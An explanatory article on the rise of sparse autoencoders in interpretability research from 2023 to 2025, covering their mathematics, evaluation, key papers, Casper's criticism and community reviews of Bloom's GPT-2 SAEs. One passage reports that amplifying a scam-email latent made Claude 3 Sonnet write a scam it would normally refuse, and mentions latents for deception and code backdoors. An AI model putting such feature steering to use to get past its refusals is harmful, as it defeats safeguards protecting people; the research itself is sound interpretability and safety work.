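# The rush into sparse autoencoders among new interpretability researchers, 2023 to 2025

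## What a sparse autoencoder does and why researchers wanted one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs hoping that each entry will match one idea a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or legal language. After a group of results appeared in late 2023, many newcomers took up the method, including junior and independent researchers. Tests in 2024 and 2025 lowered expectations, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind published a negative result and changed its priorities.

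### The problem with single neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. The residual stream is 512 numbers long in Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

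Parts of a transformer contain neurons, units that output one number each. The model would be easier to understand if each neuron had its own meaning, with one firing on French, for example, and another on questions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some networks have neurons like this, but that they seem rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a small model in which a single neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and knowing that it is active tells you very little about what the model has detected in the text.

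There is even less reason to interpret the numbers in the residual stream one by one. If you rotated the whole vector and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the numbers would change but the model's outputs would stay the same.

Researchers therefore look for directions, on the working assumption that an activation is roughly a weighted sum, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature and each weight a gives the strength of that feature on the current token. "Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Here, "feature" means a concept that the model itself may represent, and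 "latent" means an entry in an SAE's dictionary, which may or may not capture a feature. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper that accompanied a large public set of SAEs, makes the same distinction, but earlier papers normally used "feature" for both.

### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions may overlap a little, the number that fit can grow exponentially with n. A reading along one direction then also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the required ordering as far fewer active features than neurons, and far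 fewer neurons than features.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

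A neuron can also become polysemantic when the network has no more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features, each represented by its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles.

Bricken and colleagues give a different example, in which one neuron can only be on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each call for a different next token. The lowest achievable prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on one feature and about 0.7 if it fires on two. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without any overlap between directions. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a trained language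 model.

If superposition is at least part of the explanation, the units of meaning lie along directions that nobody knows in advance, and there are too many of them for methods such as principal component analysis, which return at most one direction per dimension. Bricken and colleagues listed some uses for a method that could find these directions without a prior list of concepts: watching for a particular feature while the model runs, changing the model's behaviour by changing that feature's value, and showing that the model relied on a given property in a given answer. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, add that the hypothesis need not be true for the method to be useful, because a sparse, understandable and faithful description of activations would help even if some of the model's computation took another form.

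### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a vector z of latent values:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. The encoder multiplies that row with the activation to get a score, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is active when its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

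x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's value, then sums the results and a constant offset to get x̂. The reconstruction error is the difference between x and x̂.

The dictionary is usually much larger than the activation. Bricken and colleagues worked with activations of 512 numbers and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. The language model itself stays fixed throughout, and no human labels go in. Training adjusts only the SAE's weights and biases, so as to reduce this loss:

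L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

This is the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which falls as the copy gets closer to the original. This term would be nearly useless on its own, because an SAE with two latents for every number in the activation, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, can copy every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about the model.

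The second term is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ, and it falls when the SAE uses fewer and smaller latents. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ pushes more latents to zero and loses information, while a low λ keeps the copy accurate but leaves more latents active and makes them harder to interpret. Researchers want neither extreme. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, but it would explain nothing because it would in effect have one entry for every possible activation.

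Researchers would prefer the loss to penalise the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps, so ordinary training has no slope to follow. They penalise the sum of the latents' values instead. They also fix the length of every decoder column at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking all the latents and lengthening the columns to match.

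Replacing the count with a sum makes the latents' values too small. Suppose a latent should have the value 1 and λ is also 1. The loss for a value z is then (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 0.5, so training settles on half the correct value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this shrinkage, and removing it was one aim of later encoder designs.

The encoder is deliberately simple. Mathematicians have stronger procedures for finding sparse descriptions, which search afresh for the best combination on each input. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose SAEs because they can handle far more data, and because a stronger procedure might find structure that the language model cannot use. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the language model, so the model can plausibly extract the same structure the encoder does.

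### A worked example

Suppose activations have two dimensions and a dictionary has three latents, whose directions d1, d2 and d3 have length one and lie 120 degrees apart in the plane. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this arrangement with three colours. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder, as in Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs, and that there are no biases. The score of a latent is then the dot product of its direction with the activation. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two.

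Suppose first that only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, so the activation is 2·d1. The three scores are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative scores are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the latents (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 2·d1, which is exactly the original activation.

If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activation is d1 + d2. The first score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the second feature's overlap with the first subtracts 0.5, and the second score is 0.5 for the same reason. The third is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The latents are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), so the right ones are active but at half strength. The decoder returns 0.5·d1 + 0.5·d2. Since d1 + d2 has length 1, the error has length 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25.

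The outcome is worse when all three features are present at equal strength, because their directions sum to zero. The activation is then the same as if no feature were present, and Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

The SAE's accuracy therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features appears independently on 1% of tokens, about 3 tokens in 100 contain exactly one of them and only about 3 in 10,000 contain two or more, so the SAE is almost always right. If each appears on half of all tokens, two or more coincide on half of all tokens, and the SAE is wrong about half the time.

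The example also shows why the sparsity penalty is needed. Because the three directions sum to zero, the latents (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and endless other combinations all rebuild the activation 2·d1 exactly, so they have the same squared error. The penalty favors (2, 0, 0), whose latents sum to 2, over (3, 1, 1), whose latents sum to 5. This sparse answer is the correct one only if the model's features really are sparse.

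### How researchers judge a trained SAE

The simplest measure is L0, the average number of latents active per token. Karvonen and colleagues report that researchers usually aim for an L0 between 20 and 200, in dictionaries with thousands of latents or more. L0 means little without a measure of accuracy, usually explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

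A small error can still do damage if it falls on something the language model needs. Researchers therefore run the model, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue from there. They then measure the model's loss at predicting the next token. To turn this into a score, they compare it with the loss of the untouched model and with the loss when the activation is set to all zeros:

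loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.4 and the loss with zeros is 10. The score is 7.6 / 8, or 95%. This makes the reconstruction sound better than it is, because zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead. If that gave a loss of 6, the same SAE would score 90%. Shi and colleagues warn that scores based on different reference points are not comparable.

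These three measures don't measure whether a person can understand the latents. Reading examples by hand is practical for a few dozen latents but hardly for 100,000, so researchers have a language model do it, a procedure called automated interpretation.

1. Describe. Collect passages on which the latent is active, show them to a language model, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
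2. Predict. Give a language model the description together with new passages, some that activate the latent and some chosen at random, and ask it to predict where the latent will be active.
3. Score. Compare the predictions with what the latent actually did.

Cunningham and colleagues scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual values. Of the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, one was described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" and scored 0.55. Another, described as "legal terms and court case references", scored 0.19. A third, supposedly about actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so its description was no help. Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler version in which the language model only has to identify which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. Researchers dispute whether a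 good score shows that a latent corresponds to anything the model uses.

All four measures are limited because no one has a list of the features a language model really uses. L0 measures sparsity, explained variance and loss recovered measure the accuracy of the copy, and automated interpretation compares a latent with a description of that same latent. A dictionary can score well on all of them even if its directions differ from the model's own. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that the training loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which are separate goals from recovering the true structure.

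Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, where the true directions were known because the experimenters chose them. The data had 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and each SAE had 3,200 latents. Two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the directions. Another type found 99.9% of them when features fired at a constant rate. In a real model the true directions are unknown, so no one can check which outcome has occurred, and explained variance is a poor guide.

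Early on, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work, as most of machine learning uses test loss. They found none satisfactory, so they relied on a mix of reconstruction error, how often latents fired, toy problems with known answers, and inspecting the latents directly.

### Probes and steering

Researchers can partly work around the missing list by choosing a concept for which labels exist. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, such as sentences marked as positive or negative in sentiment. A dense probe uses the whole activation, while a k-sparse probe can use only k latents. Karvonen and colleagues select these latents by comparing each one's average value on positive and negative examples. If a probe with k = 1 does well, a single latent tracks the concept closely, even though the SAE wasn't trained to find that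 concept. An SAE might also find concepts that no one had thought to look for, which a probe can't do because someone has to name its concept beforehand.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention such as steering, which changes a model's output by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The direction can come from an SAE's decoder, or simply from the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. To test a latent that fired on Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the latent at its highest observed value, and looked at how the continuation changed.

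With an SAE there is a clean way to make such an edit. If z holds the original latent values and z′ the altered ones, the new activation is

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

which changes only the chosen latents and carries the reconstruction error over untouched. Feeding the model the edited reconstruction would be simpler, but any change in its output would then mix the effect of the edit with the damage from an imperfect copy. Even the clean version, Lamsiyah and colleagues caution, can produce an activation unlike any that the model meets in normal use.

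## The results of 2022 to 2024 that drew people in

Between December 2022 and June 2024, SAEs went from an exercise on artificial data to dictionaries with millions of latents for commercial language models. Researchers outside the large laboratories did much of the early work, cheaply enough that others could copy it.

### Known directions in artificial data

Elhage and colleagues had suggested that dictionary learning might undo superposition. Dictionary learning methods find a set of directions whose sparse sums reproduce some data. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tried one of the simplest, an SAE, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

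The three researchers made up data whose true features they knew. They drew random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and built each artificial activation by adding up a few of them at random strengths. To make the data more realistic, they let some directions appear more often than others and made some tend to appear together. They then trained an SAE on the sums alone and compared its decoder columns with the directions they had started from. Their score was the mean max cosine similarity:

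MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

Here the g's are the n true directions and the d's are the decoder columns. The formula takes each true direction's similarity to its most similar column, then averages these similarities. A score of 1 means every true direction has an exact match in the dictionary.

The SAE recovered almost all of the directions, which slightly surprised the researchers. They had thought it might reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions, as it did when they set the sparsity penalty too low. But the result held across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The test was easier than the later one by Korznikov and colleagues, which had 32 directions per dimension instead of two.

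You can't compute this score for a real model, so they proposed three indirect signs of success. The first was the point at which dead latents, which never activate, start to appear. The second was a range of penalties over which the loss barely changes. The third was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the reasoning that there are many wrong dictionaries and only one right one. When they tried the method on a small six-layer language model, the results looked so different from those on artificial data that they called for more experiments. They published anyway so that others could start building on the method.

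Others built on the report. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial-data experiment with code anyone could use. Bricken and colleagues write that Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Robert Huben took part in partial replications, and that Riggs went on to find interpretable latents in a six-layer language model. These three then joined Sharkey and Aidan Ewart to write the first of the two papers that made SAEs popular.

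### A paper from outside the large laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues released their paper in September 2023 and published it in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. None of the five authors listed a large AI company as an affiliation. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs listed EleutherAI, an open research group. Cunningham also listed MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and Ewart also listed the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Sharkey was by then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Huben listed no institution.

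Riggs and Huben had grants from the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, which both fund AI safety work. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for automated interpretation. Training took little computing power, since a run on 5 to 50 million activations finished in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

They mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24. They first asked whether SAE latents are easier to interpret than directions found by other means. For each layer of the smaller model, they took 150 directions from each of five sources: the SAE, the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are far from normally distributed. They scored the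 directions by automated interpretation, in which GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and GPT-3.5 made the predictions.

The SAE's latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the lead shrank with depth. Independent component analysis did about as well by layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues thought SAEs might work less well in later layers. They also pointed out that late features are often best explained by their effect on the model's output, and the language model that wrote the descriptions was not given information about that effect.

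Their second question was whether the latents play a part in what the model does. They used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The test had four steps:

1. Run the model on a changed sentence, with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and save the latent values and the output.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, and replace some of its latent values at one layer with the saved ones.
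3. Measure how far the new output still is from the output for the changed sentence.
4. Repeat with more latents, adding them in an order chosen by an existing search algorithm.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" (2023) reported that, at layer 11 of Pythia-410M, moving the output a given distance toward a target required changing fewer SAE latents than principal components. The total change to the activation was also smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, the sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, so they could not bring the output as close to the target, however many latents were changed.

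This was one simple task, and Cunningham and colleagues said more work was needed to know whether the result would generalise. They also reported how much their SAEs missed. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40. The method had mixed success on neurons because many latents were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to interpret, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons.

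### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published their own paper on 4 October 2023. They described the other team's work as a parallel investigation and credited Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic still considered them one option among several.

For "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer and studied the outputs of its 512 neurons. They expected such a small model to have fewer features, and SAEs for it take little compute to train. With only one layer, it is also easy to calculate how each latent affects the model's prediction of the next token. The main dictionary has 4,096 latents, eight per neuron.

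One of those latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron had a similar role, and the one that correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

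Bricken and colleagues chose that example because it was easy to check, so they also needed to know how interpretable a typical latent is. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Most earlier studies had used only the text that activates a neuron most strongly, which can make a neuron with several meanings seem to have just one. Jermyn therefore rated examples from the whole range of activation values, covering 412 groups of examples from 162 latents and neurons. The team regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the neuron represented.

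That is a large gap, but it comes from one rater, an author of the paper. Latents also did better on an automated test, but by a smaller margin. Given a description of a latent or neuron, a language model had to predict which tokens that latent or neuron makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The team also checked whether the SAE was finding structure in the model or only in the text. They randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on it. Many of the new SAE's latents responded to a single token, and the team could not make much sense of the others. From reading these latents by hand, they concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than the text alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) instead compared random and trained models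 using standard SAE quality measures, and found broadly similar scores.

The two 2023 papers support each other more than two similar experiments would, because the teams made different choices at almost every step. The outside team studied the residual stream of existing models, while Anthropic studied the neurons of a model trained for the purpose. Anthropic trained on at least 160 times as many activations. It gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, while the outside team mostly used the same weights for both. Only Anthropic reset dead latents during training so that they could learn something new. Both teams found latents that were easier to interpret than the alternatives. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, reported that the core results also seemed to hold on another one-layer model.

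Bricken and colleagues were least sure how much of the model they had explained. Their main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss and their largest recovered 94.5%, but they advised readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would take more latents than the last. Some latents might also have several meanings that show only at low activation values.

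They also worried about how much compute SAEs would need. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and the dictionary has 100 latents for each neuron. Each of the million latents has 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so the SAE has 20 billion parameters for one layer. Training it might take more compute than training the original model. They still saw some good news in this, because large AI companies are good at solving such engineering problems.

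### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic spent much of the next eight months on that problem. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. Cunningham was now a co-author. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all were trained on the residual stream at the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

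Many of the latents represented more abstract ideas than those in the one-layer model. One responded to errors in Python, C and Scheme code but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When the researchers held it at a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they held it at a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

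The best-known latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, even though the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to a version of the model altered in this way, called Golden Gate Claude, which let people see what a latent does without reading a paper.

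Robert AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, welcomed the scale and the demonstration but worried about naming latents after the text that activates them most. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, also activates weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception, hidden backdoors in code, biological weapons and scam emails. Raising the value of the scam latent could make the model write a scam email that it would normally refuse to. The researchers warned readers not to conclude too much from these findings. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar, so a latent for deception does not show that the model lies. They also wrote that their work did not show that any latent was useful for safety.

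Scaling Monosemanticity also included a small test of whether simpler methods could do the same job as a sparse autoencoder. The researchers took the few positive and negative examples they had used to find certain latents and computed directions from the difference in average activation. They could not interpret these directions, and steering with them mostly failed, even where steering with the latent had worked. But they had only a handful of examples for each direction, and they said it remained to be seen whether the sparse autoencoder's advantage would matter in practice.

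The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the data. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The largest had about 12 million, because 65% of its latents were dead. They thought that finding every feature in every layer by the same method would take much more computing than training the model had.

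OpenAI published a dictionary for GPT-4 in June 2024. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained 16 million latents on activations from 40 billion tokens. They used a different encoder, TopK, which Anthropic also found better than the standard one. OpenAI reported that many latents had no clear meaning, and that when it replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. It also said that a full map of such a model might need billions or trillions of latents.

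Even so, the mood at Anthropic had changed by July 2024, when Chris Olah, a senior author on both of its papers, wrote about "the next five hurdles" for the field in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

### Enumerative safety and a weaker hope

The most ambitious hope for SAEs is enumerative safety, a term Cunningham and colleagues took from Elhage and colleagues. It would involve listing all of a model's features, explaining how the model uses them, and so guaranteeing that it will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. Cunningham and colleagues called this an ambitious dream and hoped that SAEs were a step towards it.

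A guarantee like this requires a complete dictionary, because you can't search for a latent that the SAE never learned. The dictionaries of 2024 fell far short of that, with latents missing for about 40% of London's boroughs. Each latent also has to be active whenever its concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found hard to measure. Even the Arabic latent in the one-layer model missed some Arabic tokens, including several cases of the prefix that means "the", where a different latent was active instead. Finally, researchers would have to know what the model does with each feature, since a latent for deception may be active when the model is only processing text about deception.

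The weaker hope was that SAEs would help researchers explore a model and notice things they had not thought to look for. Even an incomplete dictionary can do that. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits, but the third puzzled them until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe to distinguish base64 that encodes text from other base64.

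Results of this kind were the stronger argument for SAEs in 2024. But a researcher who makes an unexpected discovery with an SAE still has to show that it is correct and that a method that takes fewer resources would have missed it.

### Casper's criticism and the replies

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, giving each a probability. On the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Casper (2024) judged in *EIS XIII* that it had achieved three of the ten. These included a proof of concept for a useful kind of task, but not finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods could. His probabilities implied that it would achieve about 3.7, so its score was −0.74, the number achieved minus the number expected.

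He called the experiments brilliant but thought the paper relied on hand-picked examples and never tested SAEs against established methods on a practical task. He also worried about publicity. Anthropic presented its interpretability research as safety work, and he had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" explained it better. As an example of the consequences, he cited a policy memo arguing that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding AI models. He did not think SAE research was misguided, and he pointed to other recent work that had used SAEs on tasks of practical interest.

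Several people defended Anthropic in the comments. One blamed the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for the claim in the memo, since Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained to be done. Casper largely accepted this but still thought that sweeping statements about interpretable features contributed to the misunderstanding. Another said that it was important to know whether SAEs work on large models at all, and that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment.

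A third asked whether steering already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had looked at which latents they had and then shown what those could do. He wanted them to choose a list of changes in advance, make those changes with SAEs, and compare the results with those of other editing methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because an SAE needs so much compute before anyone can use it.

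Other commenters shared his doubts. One had looked at the latent for dangerous AI and found that some passages clearly about the subject activated it only weakly. An alarm based on such a latent would have to go off at any value above zero, and it might still miss cases. Another commenter thought that enumerative safety would need much better technology and far more precise results, and preferred that researchers try less ambitious uses first.

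Casper was right on the central point. Anthropic had not tested its latents against simpler methods, apart from the small comparison with directions computed from a few examples. His defenders were also right that outsiders could run such tests, and many people were able to try. The moderator who chose his post for wider display on the online forum LessWrong called mechanistic interpretability "one of the most accessible/hottest" kinds of technical AI safety work.

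## How newcomers got started and how many took part

Outsiders could run tests like the ones Casper asked for because SAEs for a small model cost very little to train. By early 2024, one person with a rented graphics processor could train a full set in a few days, using code and advice that other researchers had published. Joseph Bloom, for example, trained SAEs for GPT-2 small and published his training method, running times and mistakes.

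### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small

Bloom had been a computational biologist and a data scientist at a software start-up before he moved into AI safety. He joined MATS in the winter of 2023–24, where Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind mentored him. He trained SAEs there and released them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). GPT-2 small was already a weak model by then, but interpretability researchers had studied it more than almost any other.

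The model has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. For each layer, Bloom trained one SAE on the residual stream entering that layer. His model card in *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, posted under the name jbloom, gives the main settings. Each dictionary has 32 latents for every number in the activation, or 24,576 in all. He trained each SAE on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

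The obvious way to do this is to run the model over all the text once, save the activations, and train on the saved file. But 300 million activations of 768 numbers, at 4 bytes a number, take up about 0.92 terabytes. All 12 layers would take about 11 terabytes. Bloom instead kept activations for only about 500,000 tokens at a time, which take up about 1.5 gigabytes and fit in an ordinary computer's memory. The procedure, which he took from Nanda, has three steps:

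1. Run the language model on passages of 128 tokens until the buffer is full, then shuffle the activations.
2. Train the SAE on small batches drawn from the buffer.
3. When half the activations are gone, run the model on new passages to replace them, shuffle again, and continue.

The shuffling is there because Anthropic's researchers had told Nanda that a batch should contain as few tokens from the same passage as possible. A buffer of 500,000 tokens mixes about 3,900 passages.

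Each SAE took about 3 hours to train. A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train one with about 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens. He thought that run might cost $10 on an A6000, a professional graphics card. At the same hourly price, the new SAEs would cost $1.50 each, or $18 for all twelve.

The smaller training job is enough to explain the drop from 20 hours to 3, though Bloom credited several training tricks. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that the computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Bloom had halved the latents and cut the tokens by 70%, which should make training about 6.7 times faster, in line with the actual speedup. The tricks may still have helped by letting a shorter run with fewer latents reach a similar quality.

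The finished SAEs explained between 91% and 99% of the variance, with an average of 12 to 71 latents active per token. When Bloom replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-2 small's next-token prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

He wanted other people to use them. He called his code "pretty crazy right now", but once it was installed, a few lines could load an SAE together with GPT-2 small and a supply of text. He also suggested starter projects that didn't require training anything. A newcomer could look for latents that tend to be active together, latents in neighbouring layers that track the same thing, or cases where the passages that activate a latent most strongly give a misleading idea of it.

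By February 2025, 19 other posts on the same forum had linked to his. One of them, from August 2024, is titled *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in < 30 minutes on 16GB of VRAM using an S3 cache*. Some gaming computers have that much graphics memory.

### What readers found wrong with them

A reader found an error in the code within a day of the release. Bloom had used ghost gradients, an extra loss term meant to revive dead latents. The term should have used the exponential of each dead latent's encoder score, but Bloom's code applied ReLU first. A dead latent's score is negative, so ReLU turned it into zero, and the exponential was 1 for every input. The term therefore couldn't train the encoder to activate the latent on the right inputs.

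Bloom announced the error at the top of his post and ran more experiments to measure its effect. He concluded that the SAEs were still good but that he had misunderstood why so few latents in the later layers were dead. He had shrunk the dictionaries around the time he added ghost gradients, and smaller dictionaries have fewer dead latents anyway. He added corrections next to his original claims and said he would soon update the code.

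Samuel Marks, who had helped write another set of SAE tools, found a problem that mattered more to users. When he tested the SAEs for two of the layers, his sparsity figures matched Bloom's, but the loss with the reconstruction was far higher. He thought the bug was as likely to be in his own code as in Bloom's. He and Bloom checked several explanations, including differences in the text and a mix-up over the decoder's constant offset, but none explained the higher loss.

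Logan Riggs, who co-wrote the 2023 paper from outside the large laboratories, found why Marks's results differed from Bloom's. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had tested on passages of any length. When Marks looked only at the first 128 tokens, he got the same results as Bloom. Beyond that point, the reconstructions became much worse. Marks warned that anyone who used the SAEs on ordinary text would soon have problems, and suggested reporting the loss for both short and long passages. His own SAEs for Pythia-70M did not have this problem. One possible reason is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a passage, and Bloom's SAEs were not trained on positions beyond the first 128.

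Bloom's published statistics gave no hint of either problem. Other people could find them because he had released the code and the SAEs themselves.

Another reader objected to Bloom's description of the reconstructions as pretty good. A rise of 0.3 in the loss is roughly the difference between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, a model almost seven times larger. That rise came from one SAE, and using all twelve at once would presumably do more damage. Another researcher pointed out that GPT-2 and Pythia use different text and different tokens, so their losses are not strictly comparable, but guessed that the criticism was about right. Bloom agreed that he should have called the results good only in comparison with his earlier ones.

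The readers argued about whether this mattered. One side held that it mattered only if SAEs were supposed to replace the model's activations on every kind of text, and that monitoring or steering could work with a less accurate copy. The critic replied that almost any method can describe a model accurately on a narrow enough range of text. With only a single token, you could call the whole activation one "feature" and reconstruct it perfectly, but you'd learn nothing about how the model would behave on other text. Explanations based on an SAE that fails on the full range of text might have the same problem, and a researcher couldn't rely on them to predict deception in a new situation. Bloom was troubled by the loss too, but he expected better training methods to reduce it.

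### Shared code and ready-made SAEs

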